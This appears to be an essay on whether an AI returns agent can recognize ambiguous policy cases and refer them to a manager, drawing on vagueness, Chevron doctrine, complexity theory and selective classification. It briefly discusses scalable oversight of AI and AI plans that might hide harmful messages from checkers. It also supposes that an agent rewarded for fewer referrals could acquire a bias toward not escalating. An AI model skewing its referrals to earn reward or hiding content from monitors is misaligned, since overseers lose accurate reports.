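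Some philosophers consider higher-order vagueness an illusion. Bobzien (2013), in *Higher-Order Vagueness and Borderline Nestings*, argues that they have confused it with a different kind of borderline borderline case. A related dispute is whether a competent speaker ever has to call something borderline. According to the Encyclopedia, Crispin Wright concludes that there are no definite borderline cases, and Diana Raffman has evidence that a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. If Wright is correct, a reader who declines to call the evening jacket borderline is never definitely mistaken, so a test of recognition would be hard to mark.

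The opposing argument comes from language teaching. A pupil who uses "noonish" without recognizing that it has borderline cases has not yet mastered the word. If so, people learn to spot some doubtful cases as they learn a language, without having to search through readings. This counts against premise B where the doubt comes from vagueness. A fluent speaker is likely to hesitate over whether a jacket worn to a party is "unused". But fluency does not help with the cotton contract, because the name "Peerless" is not vague.

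The Encyclopedia also describes the opposite mistake, in which people wrongly take a question to be indeterminate and stop investigating too early. Anyone can find where a snake's tail begins by tracing down from the rib cage, even though the question sounds unanswerable. Similarly, an agent might flag the pre-order as contested when the shop's terms define "purchase" three paragraphs further down. To check whether a case is really contested, the agent has to consult sources it would also use to settle the case, which gives premise D some support.

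### How clear is clear enough

American courts used a scheme similar to the shop's for forty years, beginning with *Chevron* in 1984. The case concerned whether the phrase "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to let states treat all the polluting equipment in one industrial grouping as a single source. The U.S. Supreme Court (2024) later summarized *Chevron*'s two steps. If Congress had clearly answered the question, the court applied that answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible interpretation by the agency, even if the judges would have read the statute differently. Judges therefore had to recognize whether a statute was clear before anyone knew who would decide what it meant.

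Brett Kavanaugh, then a federal appeals judge and now a Supreme Court justice, criticized this arrangement in a 2016 book review. Blackman (2016), in *Kavanaugh*, quotes his complaint that judges often cannot decide between clarity and ambiguity "in a settled, principled, or evenhanded way". Kavanaugh (2017), in *Two Challenges for the Judge as Umpire*, identified two problems. He argued that judges have no agreed threshold for clarity, which might be sixty-forty or eighty-twenty, and that even if they agreed on eighty-twenty, they could not tell whether a particular statute was eighty percent clear.

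Kavanaugh illustrates the consequences with a hypothetical panel of three judges who all think an agency's rule rests on the worse reading of a statute. One finds the statute clear and would strike the rule down, but the other two find it ambiguous and defer, so the agency wins. On his account, the survival of the Affordable Care Act's requirement to buy health insurance depended on a similar disagreement. Chief Justice Roberts found the word "penalty" ambiguous enough to cover a tax, while four dissenters did not.

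The judges on the imagined panel agree on what the statute requires but disagree on whether it is unclear, which is the opposite of what we would expect if recognizing unclarity were easier. Kavanaugh would have judges stop asking whether a statute is ambiguous and look for its best reading, which is also the opposite of escalation. He thinks they can do this neutrally in most cases, as a passage quoted by Blackman shows. He makes an exception for terms such as "unreasonable" in a law on utility rates, because there Congress has left a policy decision to the agency. Judges would therefore still have to recognize which terms are of that kind.

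This is the testimony of one judge who wanted to change the doctrine, and his examples come from cases that somebody thought worth appealing. It shows that disagreement about clarity can decide important cases, but experiments are needed to show how common such disagreement is.

Garner describes a familiar sequence in which a trial court, an appeal court and the highest court each find a text unambiguous, but each gives it a different meaning. The two later courts each had a rival reading in front of them, in the judgment under review, and rejected it as unreasonable, so a failure to notice other readings cannot explain their decisions. Garner thinks judges have an incentive to find texts unambiguous, because a finding of ambiguity makes their own choice more visible and can bring in further rules, such as the rule of lenity. A shop's agent might acquire a similar bias if the shop rewarded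 it for keeping referrals down.

Overconfidence is another explanation. In *Clarity Doctrines*, Re (2019) distinguishes two ways of judging whether the law is clear. A judge can consult her own certainty about the right answer, or ask how predictably other people would reach the same one. Judges tend to regard their own views as clearly correct, so if a judge relies on certainty, her inquiry into clarity risks "collapsing into an investigation of the merits". If that happens, she has resolved the case and reported how sure she feels, rather than performing a separate, easier task. The agent that refused the pre-order would easily pass a test based on its own certainty.

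*Chevron* brought the two tasks even closer together by requiring courts to use the ordinary tools of interpretation before calling a statute ambiguous. A judge who had used those tools had already done much of the work of finding the best reading. In one of the cases that reached the Supreme Court in 2024, the appeals court had declined to say whether its conclusion fell under *Chevron*'s first step or its second.

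The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* on 28 June 2024 and told judges to exercise independent judgment instead, as the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains. The Court's main ground was that the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts, not agencies, to decide questions of law. It did not find that nobody can tell clear statutes from unclear ones. It mentioned inconsistency among judges when it rejected the argument that deference keeps the law uniform.

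The majority and the dissent also disagreed about what an ambiguity is. In the majority's view, every statute has "a single, best meaning", so the court always has a legal question to answer. The dissent, as Capps describes it, held that Congress's instructions can fail to settle a case, leaving a question of policy. Sending an unclear case to the agency makes much more sense on the dissent's view than on the majority's. Judges still have to recognize when the law is unclear to apply the rule of lenity and some limits on officials' liability.

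### Lists and rankings

The simplest reply, aimed at premise D, is that knowing which readings exist is different from knowing which is best. In *Raffles*, once everybody knew about the two ships, they knew every reading, but that gave them no reason to prefer the October ship to the December one. The buyers' lawyer argued that the parties had never agreed on a ship, in which case neither reading was better. With the evening jacket, too, the two readings come to mind quickly, but choosing between them is difficult.

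In the pre-order case, by contrast, the difficult part is thinking of the delivery reading. A manager who has thought of it will probably accept the return easily, because the other reading gives pre-order customers a right of return that expires before their parcel arrives. An agent may therefore be good at finding readings and poor at ranking them, or the reverse. Premise D is false if it means that a complete list of readings settles the case.

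The two tasks still overlap, since an agent may need the same definitions and surrounding text for both. But an agent in an escalation scheme can stop earlier than a judge applying *Chevron* could. Re points out that a finding of clarity or ambiguity often determines who wins, so a judge who called a statute ambiguous too soon might make the wrong side win. If the shop's agent flags the pre-order and the manager finds a definition of "purchase" in the terms, she has lost only a few minutes. The agent can therefore leave some of the shared work to her, though it will raise more false alarms.

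### Living with a blurred line

Premise C is vulnerable to a different reply, which is that the agent does not need to know exactly where reasonableness ends. Doerfler (2023), in *How Clear is “Clear”?*, argues that calling a text clear means that it is clear enough for present purposes. Legal doctrines have different purposes, so he finds it neither surprising nor worrying that they require different degrees of clarity. Some doctrines tell a court what to do when it is still unsure what a statute means, on the theory that erring in one direction is "playing it safe". Whether that direction is safer is a practical question that judges can answer without a general theory of clarity.

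The shop can work out its threshold from the costs. Suppose, as before, that a referral costs one unit and a missed contested case does harm h. If the agent puts the probability that a case is contested at p, it should refer the case when

p × h > 1.

With h = 20, the agent should refer any request with more than a 5 percent chance of being contested. This deals with Kavanaugh's first problem, where to put the threshold, but not his second, how to measure clarity. Re thinks percentages mislead here, partly because it is unclear what they measure. They might be a tally of reasons, the odds that an interpreter would keep her opinion if she had perfect information, or the share of qualified interpreters who would agree. The shop can at least specify what p means. If the manager reviews a random sample of requests, about 5 in 100 of those the agent rated at p = 5 percent should turn out to be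 contested.

Higher-order vagueness does little harm in such a scheme. The shop could tell its agent to refer every jacket that a customer has worn for more than five minutes. The clear cases do not end exactly at five minutes, but a jacket worn for six minutes is almost as clear a case as one worn for four, so it matters little which side of the line it falls on. The philosophical argument shows that any line will be partly arbitrary, but the harm this does depends on how many doubtful cases there are. If 60 of the shop's 1,000 requests are doubtful, the manager spends five extra hours on them at five minutes each.

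Doerfler also answers the fear that judges will call a text clear or unclear to get the result they want. A judge willing to do that can just as easily call a somewhat unlikely reading "more likely than not", so Kavanaugh's search for the best reading is open to the same abuse. Doerfler thinks honest disagreements about how clear a text must be are very often legal disputes about the purpose of the doctrine. The shop's manager can end such a dispute by choosing a threshold.

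So premise C is too strong. A rough idea of what is reasonable is enough, if it leaves a margin for error. But the margin protects only against small errors of judgment. If the courts in Garner's sequence dismissed readings that deserved to be taken seriously, their errors were large. The margin also doesn't help in the pre-order case, where the delivery reading has not occurred to the agent.

### Searching without listing everything

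Premise B also sets too high a standard. Few people who call a rule clear have considered every possible reading of it, and they are often right. An agent could approximate the search by trying to think of rival readings several times and passing the case if none of them changes the verdict. Suppose that each attempt has a probability q of producing the reading that matters, and that the attempts are independent. The probability of still missing it after n attempts is

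(1 − q)ⁿ.

| Chance of finding the reading on one attempt | Attempts needed to bring the chance of a miss below 5% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0 | no number is enough |

The agent can improve its chances of spotting that the rule is unclear by working backwards from the opposite verdict. For the pre-order to be in time, the 30 days would have to start on 16 March or later, and the obvious event after that date is the delivery. The agent can do this without listing everything "purchase" could mean.

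An approximate search therefore defeats premise B as a general requirement, but not for readings that the agent has little or no chance of producing. Repeated attempts by the same agent are not fully independent. If it overlooks the delivery reading once because it always thinks of buying as paying, it will probably overlook it again. To spot the ambiguity in the cotton contract, the agent would have had to ask whether another ship had the same name, which few readers would think to do. The agent also can't count its misses from its records, because it recorded them as clear cases.

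People with an interest in the outcome sometimes supply the missing reading. The customer whose return the agent refused will probably reply that the jacket came only five days ago, and the buyers in *Raffles* had good reason to bring up the second ship. But customers complain about refusals much more than about refunds. If the agent overlooked a reading that favors the shop, the customer keeps the money and has no reason to mention that reading.

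## Whether checking being easier than producing supports the argument

When the customer with the pre-ordered jacket complains that it arrived only five days ago, she gives the agent a reading it had missed. The agent then only has to judge whether "purchase" can reasonably mean delivery, and whether that changes the verdict. People who write about AI often say in such cases that verification (checking a proposed answer) is easier than generation (producing one). This slogan supports the argument for escalation if spotting a hard case is like checking and settling it is like producing. But when the agent first reads a request, it usually has no alternative reading to check.

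### Sudoku and the class NP

A Sudoku is a nine-by-nine grid with some digits filled in. The solver has to complete it so that each row, column and three-by-three box contains every digit from 1 to 9. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that solving a Sudoku takes a lot of time because the solver has to try many candidates, but checking a finished grid is trivial. The checker looks at nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, and never has to guess.

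Computer scientists describe this kind of task with a class called NP, which contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. One example is whether a Sudoku of any size has a solution, because a completed grid proves that it does. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without being given a proof. Most computer scientists believe that some questions in NP are not in P, although nobody has proved it. This belief is the formal version of the slogan.

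The definition of NP requires short proofs only for "yes" answers. If a Sudoku has no solution, there is no completed grid to show, and the obvious way to prove it impossible is to rule out every way of filling it in. "Is this Sudoku impossible?" belongs to coNP, the class of questions for which every "no" has a short proof, in this case a completed grid. Computer scientists generally suspect that NP and coNP are different, which would mean that some questions in coNP have "yes" answers with no short proof.

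### Leike on supervising AI

Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, relied on the principle that checking is easier than producing in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He wanted AI systems to do much of the research on making AI safe and people to evaluate the results, which only works if evaluating research takes less effort than doing it. He thought the principle held widely. For example, spectators who can't play football well can tell who is winning a match, and people can choose between smartphones they couldn't build.

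His figures for academic research come from NeurIPS, a large AI conference. He estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet reviewing committees agreed 77 percent of the time on whether to accept one. That rate is less impressive than it looks, since two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5 percent of the time.

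Leike's example of a software bug is closer to the problem of unclear rules. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) observed that people are not very good at finding bugs. If a language model points to a line and gives an input that makes the program fail, a person can confirm the bug much more easily than she could have found it. He added that the model might not find every bug.

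He also listed exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is yours. A reviewer who suspects a deliberately hidden flaw in a program and cannot safely run it might find it easier to rewrite the program from scratch than to find the flaw.

### Wentworth's counterexample

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the researcher John Wentworth disputed the general claim that checking is easier than producing. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since it can just print one word and stop. But no program can decide, for every program, whether that program halts. Wentworth concluded that the claim holds only "among problems for which verification is easy". People form the intuition that checking is easier from problems in NP, which by definition have answers that are easy to check.

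One commenter replied that checking becomes easy again if whoever writes the program must also prove that it halts, and the checker may send back any proof that is too hard to follow. Another commenter compared the example to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. The builder can make it twelve inches to be safe. Someone who receives a pile barely over six inches needs precise instruments and a philosophical account of "tall" to confirm its height, but she can ask for more sand instead.

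Wentworth answered that checking becomes hard when the checker has to be right about every possible input, especially if someone is choosing inputs to fool the checker. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. The other side replied that a reasonable chance of catching problems is enough to make delegation useful.

The shop's agent can't change the case it is given. A customer who wore her jacket for an evening can supply more facts, but she can't make the jacket unworn. Peyrichou (2026) makes a similar point about grammar in *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry*: whoever analyzes a sentence has to take it as it comes, while whoever produces one is often free to choose. Likewise, anyone inventing an example for the refund rule can choose a clear case or a contested one, but the agent has to sort the cases that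 customers send.

### Checking an alleged ambiguity and finding one

The slogan compares producing an answer with checking that same answer, but the argument for escalation compares two different questions: whether a rule is unclear and what it requires. To check a resolution, an agent would have to read the manager's ruling on the evening jacket and judge whether it was right. An agent that flags the jacket doesn't evaluate a ruling, so recognizing that a rule is unclear is not the same as checking a resolution.

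The slogan applies more naturally within recognition, where an agent can either check an ambiguity that someone alleges or find one unaided.

| Task | What the agent starts with | What it has to do | Sudoku counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check an alleged ambiguity | the rule, the case and a rival reading | judge whether the reading is reasonable and changes the verdict | check a completed grid |
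| Find an ambiguity unaided | the rule and the case | think of such a reading | complete the grid |
| Confirm that a case is clear | the rule and the case | rule out every such reading | prove a grid impossible |
| Settle a contested case | the rule, the case and the known readings | find the best reading and justify it | pick the best of several solutions, given some standard |

Checking is easy in the first row, but an agent working alone has to do the tasks in the second and third. Confirming that a case is clear requires a claim about all reasonable readings, which was the point of the objection in the previous section. Settling a contested case to the highest standard does too, because a reading is best only if no other is better. The slogan therefore doesn't show that spotting a hard case unaided is easier than settling it.

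Software security has the same three tasks. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, a defender of the slogan conceded that showing that a program is secure is much harder than writing a secure one, but thought it quite easy to verify a correct claim that a program has a particular hole. Another participant asked how this helps. People can fix every problem an AI system points out and still have no grounds to believe that none is left. The shop has the same difficulty when nobody proposes a rival reading, because the rule may be clear or the rival reading may not have occurred to anyone.

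### Short proofs for contested and clear cases

A case is contested if any two reasonable readings conflict over it, and clear otherwise. Suppose that every reasonable reading fits into a few sentences, and that a program could quickly test whether a reading is reasonable and work out its verdict. The question of whether a case is contested would then be in NP, because two conflicting reasonable readings would serve as a proof that it is. The question of whether a case is clear would be in coNP. A commenter on Wentworth's post similarly described the question of whether an AI plan is free of hidden harmful messages as "more co-NPish than NP-ish", because having the plan doesn't make it easy to confirm that nothing is hidden in it.

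This classification shows only that a correct flag can come with evidence that it is correct, while a correct decision not to flag often can't. It doesn't show that contested cases are hard to find, because P lies inside NP, so some questions in NP are easy both to answer and to check.

Some clear cases do have short proofs. Suppose a customer buys a jacket in the shop at noon and brings it back two hours later with the tags on. She paid for it and took it home on the same day, so she is in time whether the purchase counts from when she paid or from when she took it home. Similarly, a program with no loops or recursive calls must halt, so a checker can approve it without solving the general halting problem.

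The shop could build a test of this kind for dates. The agent would count 30 days from the earliest possible purchase date and again from the latest, and refer the request if the two counts lead to different decisions. They do for the pre-order, so the agent would catch the case it missed before. But its job would be easy only because someone at the shop had already found the rival reading and included both dates in the test.

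### Whether a second solution exists

An agent that already has one reading of a rule and looks for another is like someone who has solved a puzzle and wonders whether it has a second solution. Sometimes having the first solution doesn't make it any easier to tell whether there is a second.

To see why, take any difficult puzzle in which the solver writes "yes" or "no" in each box, subject to conditions that are quick to check. Make a new puzzle by adding one box. If she writes "yes" in the extra box, she must write "yes" in all the others, and the original conditions no longer apply. If she writes "no" in it, the other boxes must satisfy the original conditions. The new puzzle has an obvious solution, which is "yes" in every box. It has a second solution exactly when the original puzzle has a solution. A quick method for detecting second solutions would therefore also be a quick method for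 determining whether the original puzzle can be solved.

The solution that everyone can see corresponds to the reading that comes to mind first. In this construction, it doesn't help in finding another solution, because the two are unrelated. In ordinary ambiguity, the first reading often does help. Someone who reads "unused" as "in new condition" can get to "never worn" by thinking about what else people mean by the word. The cotton contract is closer to the constructed puzzle, since a reader could know all about the October *Peerless* without knowing that another ship had the same name.

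The result also shows that recognizing an unclear rule can be harder than deciding what it requires. The new puzzle is trivial to solve, but finding out whether its solution is unique can be extremely hard. Similarly, an agent can quickly decide a request on the first reasonable reading of a rule and still not know whether the rule has other reasonable readings.

### One string and a whole grammar

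Formal language theory provides a second illustration. A context-free grammar is a set of rules for building strings. Each rule replaces a single symbol with other symbols, regardless of what is on either side of it. A parse is a way of deriving a string from the rules, and a string is ambiguous if it has two parses. Suppose a grammar allows a noun phrase to be a noun, two noun phrases joined by "and", or a noun phrase followed by "with tags". The string "coats and jackets with tags" has two parses, because "with tags" can apply to both garments or only to the jackets. If a shop accepts returns of "coats and jackets with tags", whether a coat without tags can be returned depends on which parse is right, but a jacket without tags can't be returned under either parse.

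A computer can find a parse efficiently. Peyrichou quotes Younger's 1967 result that the number of steps is proportional to the cube of the string's length, so a string twice as long takes about eight times as many steps. The number of parses can grow much faster than the cube of the length. By Peyrichou's count, ten phrases like "with tags" in a row can attach in 16,796 ways. But a program can store all the parses in a compact form that shares their common parts, and count them in polynomial time without listing them. It can therefore tell whether a string has a second parse without deciding which parse the writer intended, as the argument for escalation requires.

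By contrast, no program can determine for every context-free grammar whether the grammar gives any string two parses, as the dissertation *Ambiguity Functions of Context-Free Grammars and Languages* notes. A standard proof uses a puzzle about tiles that have text on the top and bottom. The question is whether some sequence of tiles, with repeats allowed, makes the top and bottom rows spell the same thing. For example, if one tile has "a" on top and "ab" below, and a second has "ba" on top and "a" below, laying them in that order spells "aba" in both rows. No program can answer this question for every set of tiles.

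However, any set of tiles can easily be turned into a grammar with two groups of rules. One group produces the top row of any sequence of tiles, followed by a record of the tiles used, and the other produces the bottom row followed by the same record. Some string has two parses exactly when some sequence makes the rows match. A program that could always detect an ambiguous grammar could therefore solve every tile puzzle, which no program can do.

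If a string stands for one customer's request and a grammar for the whole returns policy, the comparison is encouraging for escalation, because the agent only has to sort one request at a time and doesn't have to prove that the policy has no contested cases. A company that tests a policy on invented requests is much like a program that tries a grammar's strings one after another. The program will eventually find an ambiguous string if there is one, but if it keeps finding none, it may never have grounds to stop.

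The encouraging half depends on having a grammar, which determines every parse in advance. Nobody has written a set of rules that generates all the reasonable readings of "unused". The word "purchase" is unclear in the pre-order case even though the sentence has only one relevant parse.

Finding a rival reading also means producing something under constraints, since the rival has to fit the words, be reasonable and reverse the verdict. Peyrichou cites a result by Brew that illustrates how much constraints can matter. Deciding whether a given string fits a context-free grammar is quick, but arranging a given collection of words into a string that fits one is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP. So a rival that meets these constraints may be very hard to find, even when it is very easy to produce some reading of the rule.

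### One party proposes and another checks

The comparison best supports a scheme in which one model proposes rival readings and a second model or a person checks whether each is reasonable and changes the verdict. The first model's proposals don't all have to be good, because a bad one wastes only the time it takes to reject it.

Suppose that 50 of the shop's 1,000 requests are contested. The proposer finds a sound rival reading in 35 of them and nothing usable in the other 15. It also proposes weak rivals, like the rain-jacket reading, in 400 of the 950 clear cases. Without a checker, the manager would receive 435 requests. If the checker accepts every sound rival and rejects nine in ten of the weak ones, she receives 75. Easy checking therefore cuts false alarms from 400 to 40, but only better proposing can reduce the 15 misses, because a reading that was never proposed can't be checked.

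There is some evidence that a proposer helps people notice more. Leike reports that people found 50 percent more flaws in a text when a model wrote critiques for them, on a task that was not hard for people in the first place. The figure compares them with unassisted readers and doesn't measure how many flaws they still missed.

Leike described a way to estimate that in a talk. Researchers take a real answer from a model, introduce a flaw, and give each evaluator either the original or the flawed version to see who finds the problem. A shop could do something similar by deleting the definition of "purchase" from its terms and checking whether its two models flag more pre-orders as a result. Leike acknowledged a weakness in the version his team had run on summaries: people tended to insert flaws that weren't hard to find. Deleting definitions may have the same weakness, because it creates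 only ambiguities that the policy's author had already noticed and fixed.

Having two proposers argue for opposite verdicts may also help. A member of Leike's audience said that physicists often told him things about quantum gravity he did not really understand, so he had learned to get two of them to argue with each other. In the shop, one model could look for the best case for a refund and another for the best case against. This would correct the bias in customer complaints, since customers rarely point out readings that favor the shop. But if both models interpret "buying" as paying, neither will raise the possibility that it depends on delivery.

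### Reasonableness has no formal test

The analogy with NP assumes a quick test of whether a reading is reasonable, and no such test exists. A commenter on Wentworth's later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, made the same objection using the example of buying a fridge. A shopper who wants the fridge that best serves her long-term values cannot write down a formula that the right fridge would satisfy, so her problem is not in NP. Another commenter replied that complexity theory uses "problem" in a different sense, to mean a precisely stated mathematical question. Choosing a fridge is outside NP because nobody has stated it as such a question, regardless of how much computation it would take.

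Checking an alleged ambiguity is usually easier than finding one, but it requires judging whether the rival readings are reasonable. People may disagree about that, and no calculation can settle who is right, as it could for a Sudoku solution. The appeal courts in Garner's example had the rival readings in front of them and still called the text unambiguous. A checker that rejects readings too readily will dismiss some real ambiguities that had already been found.

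The hardness results can make spotting an unclear rule look harder than it is, because they concern the worst case as puzzles grow, and many individual puzzles are easy. A computer can confirm in a fraction of a second that an ordinary nine-by-nine Sudoku has only one solution. A returns policy is only a few sentences long, and if the difficulty were the number of combinations, a computer could try them all. But for a contract like the one in *Raffles*, there is no complete list of combinations to try. Worst cases matter more if someone is looking for them, as resellers might if they learned which descriptions of a worn jacket get a refund without a referral.

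Critics of Wentworth's later post objected that he had argued against the claim that verification is easy, not the claim that it is easier than generation. Users of an escalation scheme should care both about how easy it is to recognize unclear cases and about whether that is easier than resolving them. If an agent notices 60 percent of contested cases but would settle only 50 percent of all contested cases well, recognition is easier for it than resolution, but it still decides 40 percent of contested cases without telling anyone.

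## What learning theory says about knowing when one does not know

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how programs generalize from examples. Since the 1950s, researchers in this field and in pattern recognition have studied programs that can decline to answer. They have quantified the difference between deciding a case and knowing whether to decide it, but their assumptions do not always hold for rules in ordinary language.

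### Chow's rule and a panel of readers

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a system that can reject an input instead of classifying it. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs d, which is less than 0.5. If p is the probability that "permitted" is right, answering "permitted" costs 1 − p on average and answering "forbidden" costs p. The system should reject the input when both answers cost more than a rejection, that is, when

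min(p, 1 − p) > d.

For the refund rule, let p be the share of competent readers who would say "permitted", and count an answer as wrong if a reader picked at random would disagree with it. With d = 0.3, the agent should refer every case where p is between 0.3 and 0.7. This band only approximates the definition of a contested case, which sets no minimum share of readers for either reading.

The agent needs to know which side of 0.5 p is on to follow the majority, and where p lies relative to 0.3 and 0.7 to tell whether the case is contested. Both tasks would be trivial if it knew p exactly. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) points out that Chow's analysis assumes complete knowledge of the probabilities. A shop's agent, however, would have to estimate p.

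Suppose an agent asks 20 randomly chosen readers about a case and treats it as contested if between 6 and 14 of them say "permitted". If opinion among all readers is evenly divided, following the sample's majority is like tossing a coin. But the count falls between 6 and 14 about 96 percent of the time, and the agent then recognizes that the case is contested.

At p = 0.72, the case is just outside the band and counts as clear. The sample's majority matches the population's about 98 percent of the time, if a coin toss breaks ties. But the agent calls the case clear only if at least 15 readers say "permitted", which happens only about half the time. The binomial distribution gives the following figures for these and other values of p.

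| Share of all readers who say "permitted" | Status | Chance that 20 readers show the right majority | Chance that 20 readers show the right status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | contested | no majority to find | 96% |
| 55% | contested | 67% | 94% |
| 60% | contested | 81% | 87% |
| 68% | contested | 95% | 66% |
| 72% | clear | 98% | 50% |
| 90% | clear | over 99% | 99% |

Recognizing that a rule is unclear is easier than following the majority when opinion is almost evenly split, and harder near the edges of the band. The same was true with the fixed margin of error assumed earlier.

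More readers help, but the number needed grows quickly near a line. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, use a standard bound for estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. To get within ε of the true share with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to ask

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

readers. At p = 0.72 and 95 percent confidence, 39 readers are enough to show that p is above 0.5, but the bound requires about 4,600 to show that it is above 0.7. At p = 0.52 the figures are reversed, with about 4,600 readers to find the majority and 57 to show that the case is contested. The bound is cautious, and smaller samples will often do.

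Under Chow's rule, mistakes near a threshold add little to the expected loss. At p = 0.72, the expected loss is 0.28 for answering "permitted" and 0.30 for a referral, so a needless referral adds only 0.02. Similarly, an agent that had to answer at p = 0.52 would add only 0.04 by siding with the minority.

If the shop doesn't know what a referral costs, it can use another approach that El-Yaniv and Wiener describe, which fixes the number of cases the system may reject and minimizes errors on the rest. If the manager has time for 50 cases a week, the agent can send her the 50 with the most evenly divided samples. The agent then has to rank cases but doesn't have to decide where the band ends.

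Fumera, Roli and Giacinto show in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. They propose a separate threshold for each class. A shop using their method might require more agreement before refusing a return than before allowing one.

These calculations compare recognizing that a rule is unclear with finding the majority verdict. Resolution as defined here also requires a justification, which a majority doesn't provide. If 11 of 20 readers would refund the evening jacket, the agent knows which verdict is slightly more popular in the sample, but it has no justification to offer the customer or the manager.

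The sample also misses whatever its readers overlook, whether they are people or simulations. Suppose only one reader in a hundred would think of the delivery date when judging the pre-ordered jacket. Then there is an 82 percent chance that all 20 will refuse the return. If they do, the agent will classify the case as clear, even though the same readers might split evenly if someone mentioned the delivery date.

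### Learning without guessing

Li and colleagues study a stricter requirement called KWIK, short for "knows what it knows". A program receives requests one at a time, possibly chosen by an adversary. For each request, it must either answer accurately or reply "I don't know" and then see the right answer. A single inaccurate answer makes the run a failure, and the probability of failure must stay below a chosen limit. The number of "I don't know" replies must also stay below some bound.

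In the older mistake-bound model, the program always answers, and the aim is to limit the total number of mistakes. Any KWIK program can be turned into a mistake-bound program by having it guess instead of replying "I don't know", and it will then make at most as many mistakes as it used to give those replies. The reverse does not hold, because a KWIK program may need to reply "I don't know" vastly more often than a mistake-bound program would make mistakes on the same problem.

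*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, gives an example that can be adapted to the shop. Suppose exactly one of the shop's 1,024 product codes is excluded from returns, and the agent doesn't know which. An agent that always answers "returnable" makes one mistake, after which it knows the excluded code. An agent that must avoid all mistakes has to ask about every new code until it finds the excluded one, which could take 1,023 questions.

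Li and colleagues' own example uses rules that combine several conditions. Suppose a return is acceptable only if it meets every condition on a hidden list, and the conditions concern n yes-or-no facts, such as whether the tags are on. A guessing agent can begin by assuming that each fact must be both true and false. No return can satisfy that, so the agent refuses everything. The first return it wrongly refuses eliminates one of the two requirements for each fact, leaving n. Every later mistake eliminates at least one more, so the agent makes at most n + 1 mistakes. A KWIK agent may need a number of questions proportional to 2^(n/2). With 40 facts, the guessing agent makes at most 41 mistakes, while 2^(n/2) is about a million.

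The guessing agent answers nearly every request correctly, but it does not identify which of its answers are safe. In these examples, identifying the safe answers is far harder than answering well.

But "I don't know" has a narrower meaning here than "contested". Every product code has a definite status, and the agent's ignorance ends when somebody tells it the answer, whereas the evening jacket remains contested even for a reader who knows all the facts. KWIK best fits an escalation scheme in which the right answer is whatever the manager would rule and the agent must refer the cases where it can't predict her ruling.

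Li and colleagues give a general method for cases where the number of possible rules is finite. The program keeps a list of all the rules that fit the answers so far. If all of those rules give the same answer for a new case, the program gives that answer. Otherwise it requests the correct answer and crosses off the rules that were wrong. In their example, a fight breaks out at a bar whenever the instigator is there without the peacemaker, and the program doesn't know which patrons they are.

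Suppose there are three patrons, Ann, Bob and Cam, which gives six possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. One night Ann and Bob come without Cam. The owner can't predict what will happen, and a fight breaks out. The peacemaker must be Cam, since he was the only one absent, but the instigator could be Ann or Bob. If Ann and Cam come the next night, the owner can be sure there will be no fight, because Cam will keep the peace whichever of the two is the instigator. If Ann comes alone, the owner again has to say "I don't know".

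This method applies the definition of a clear case almost literally, with possible rules in place of reasonable readings. The owner can be certain about a case without knowing which possible rule is true. But the method needs a complete list of the possible rules, and according to the objection in the earlier section, recognizing that a rule is unclear requires the same kind of list.

With N possible rules, the method may ask up to N − 1 questions, because each answer might eliminate only one rule. A program that always follows the majority of the remaining rules makes at most log₂ N mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. With 1,024 possible rules, the maximums are 1,023 questions for the first approach and 10 mistakes for the second.

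Most of the cost comes from the ban on mistakes. Sayedi and colleagues show that a program allowed k mistakes needs at most

(k + 1) × N^(1/(k + 1))

With a million possible rules, the strict method, which allows no mistakes, may need to reply "I don't know" 999,999 times. The bound on these replies falls to 2,000 if one mistake is allowed, 300 if two are, and 60 if five are.

When one mistake is allowed, the program counts how many of the million rules give each verdict. If fewer than 1,000 give the minority verdict, it answers with the majority, and otherwise it asks. Each question eliminates at least 1,000 rules, so it can ask at most 1,000 questions before its mistake. After the mistake, fewer than 1,000 rules remain, and the strict method can finish with fewer than 1,000 further questions. A shop that can tolerate a few wrong decisions therefore needs far fewer referrals than one that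 insists on none.

For some kinds of rule, an agent does not need to admit ignorance often, even when few mistakes are tolerated. Suppose a shop refuses a jacket if it has any defect on a hidden list, and there are 20 possible defects. An agent that always answers may make 20 mistakes. In Sayedi and colleagues' algorithm, the agent asks when a jacket has no known disqualifying defect and exactly one defect whose status is unknown. The reply settles that defect. If a jacket has two or more unknown defects, the agent refuses it. If the refusal is wrong, none of those defects was on the list, so the mistake settles at least two of them. The agent therefore makes at most 10 mistakes, and its mistakes and questions together never exceed 20.

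All these results assume that the true rule is among the rules the agent considers. Li and colleagues leave open how to adapt KWIK when it is not. If no rule on the agent's list counts the 30 days from delivery, the agent will be certain that it should refuse the pre-order.

### Testing the best contrary reading

El-Yaniv and Wiener study selective classification, in which a program learns from a fixed set of past examples and then decides which new cases to answer. They first assume that the examples contain no errors and that the true rule belongs to a known set, called the hypothesis class. The program keeps every hypothesis that fits all the examples, and abstains on a new case exactly when two of these hypotheses disagree about it. It then never gives a wrong answer, and El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no other strategy with the same guarantee can answer more cases.

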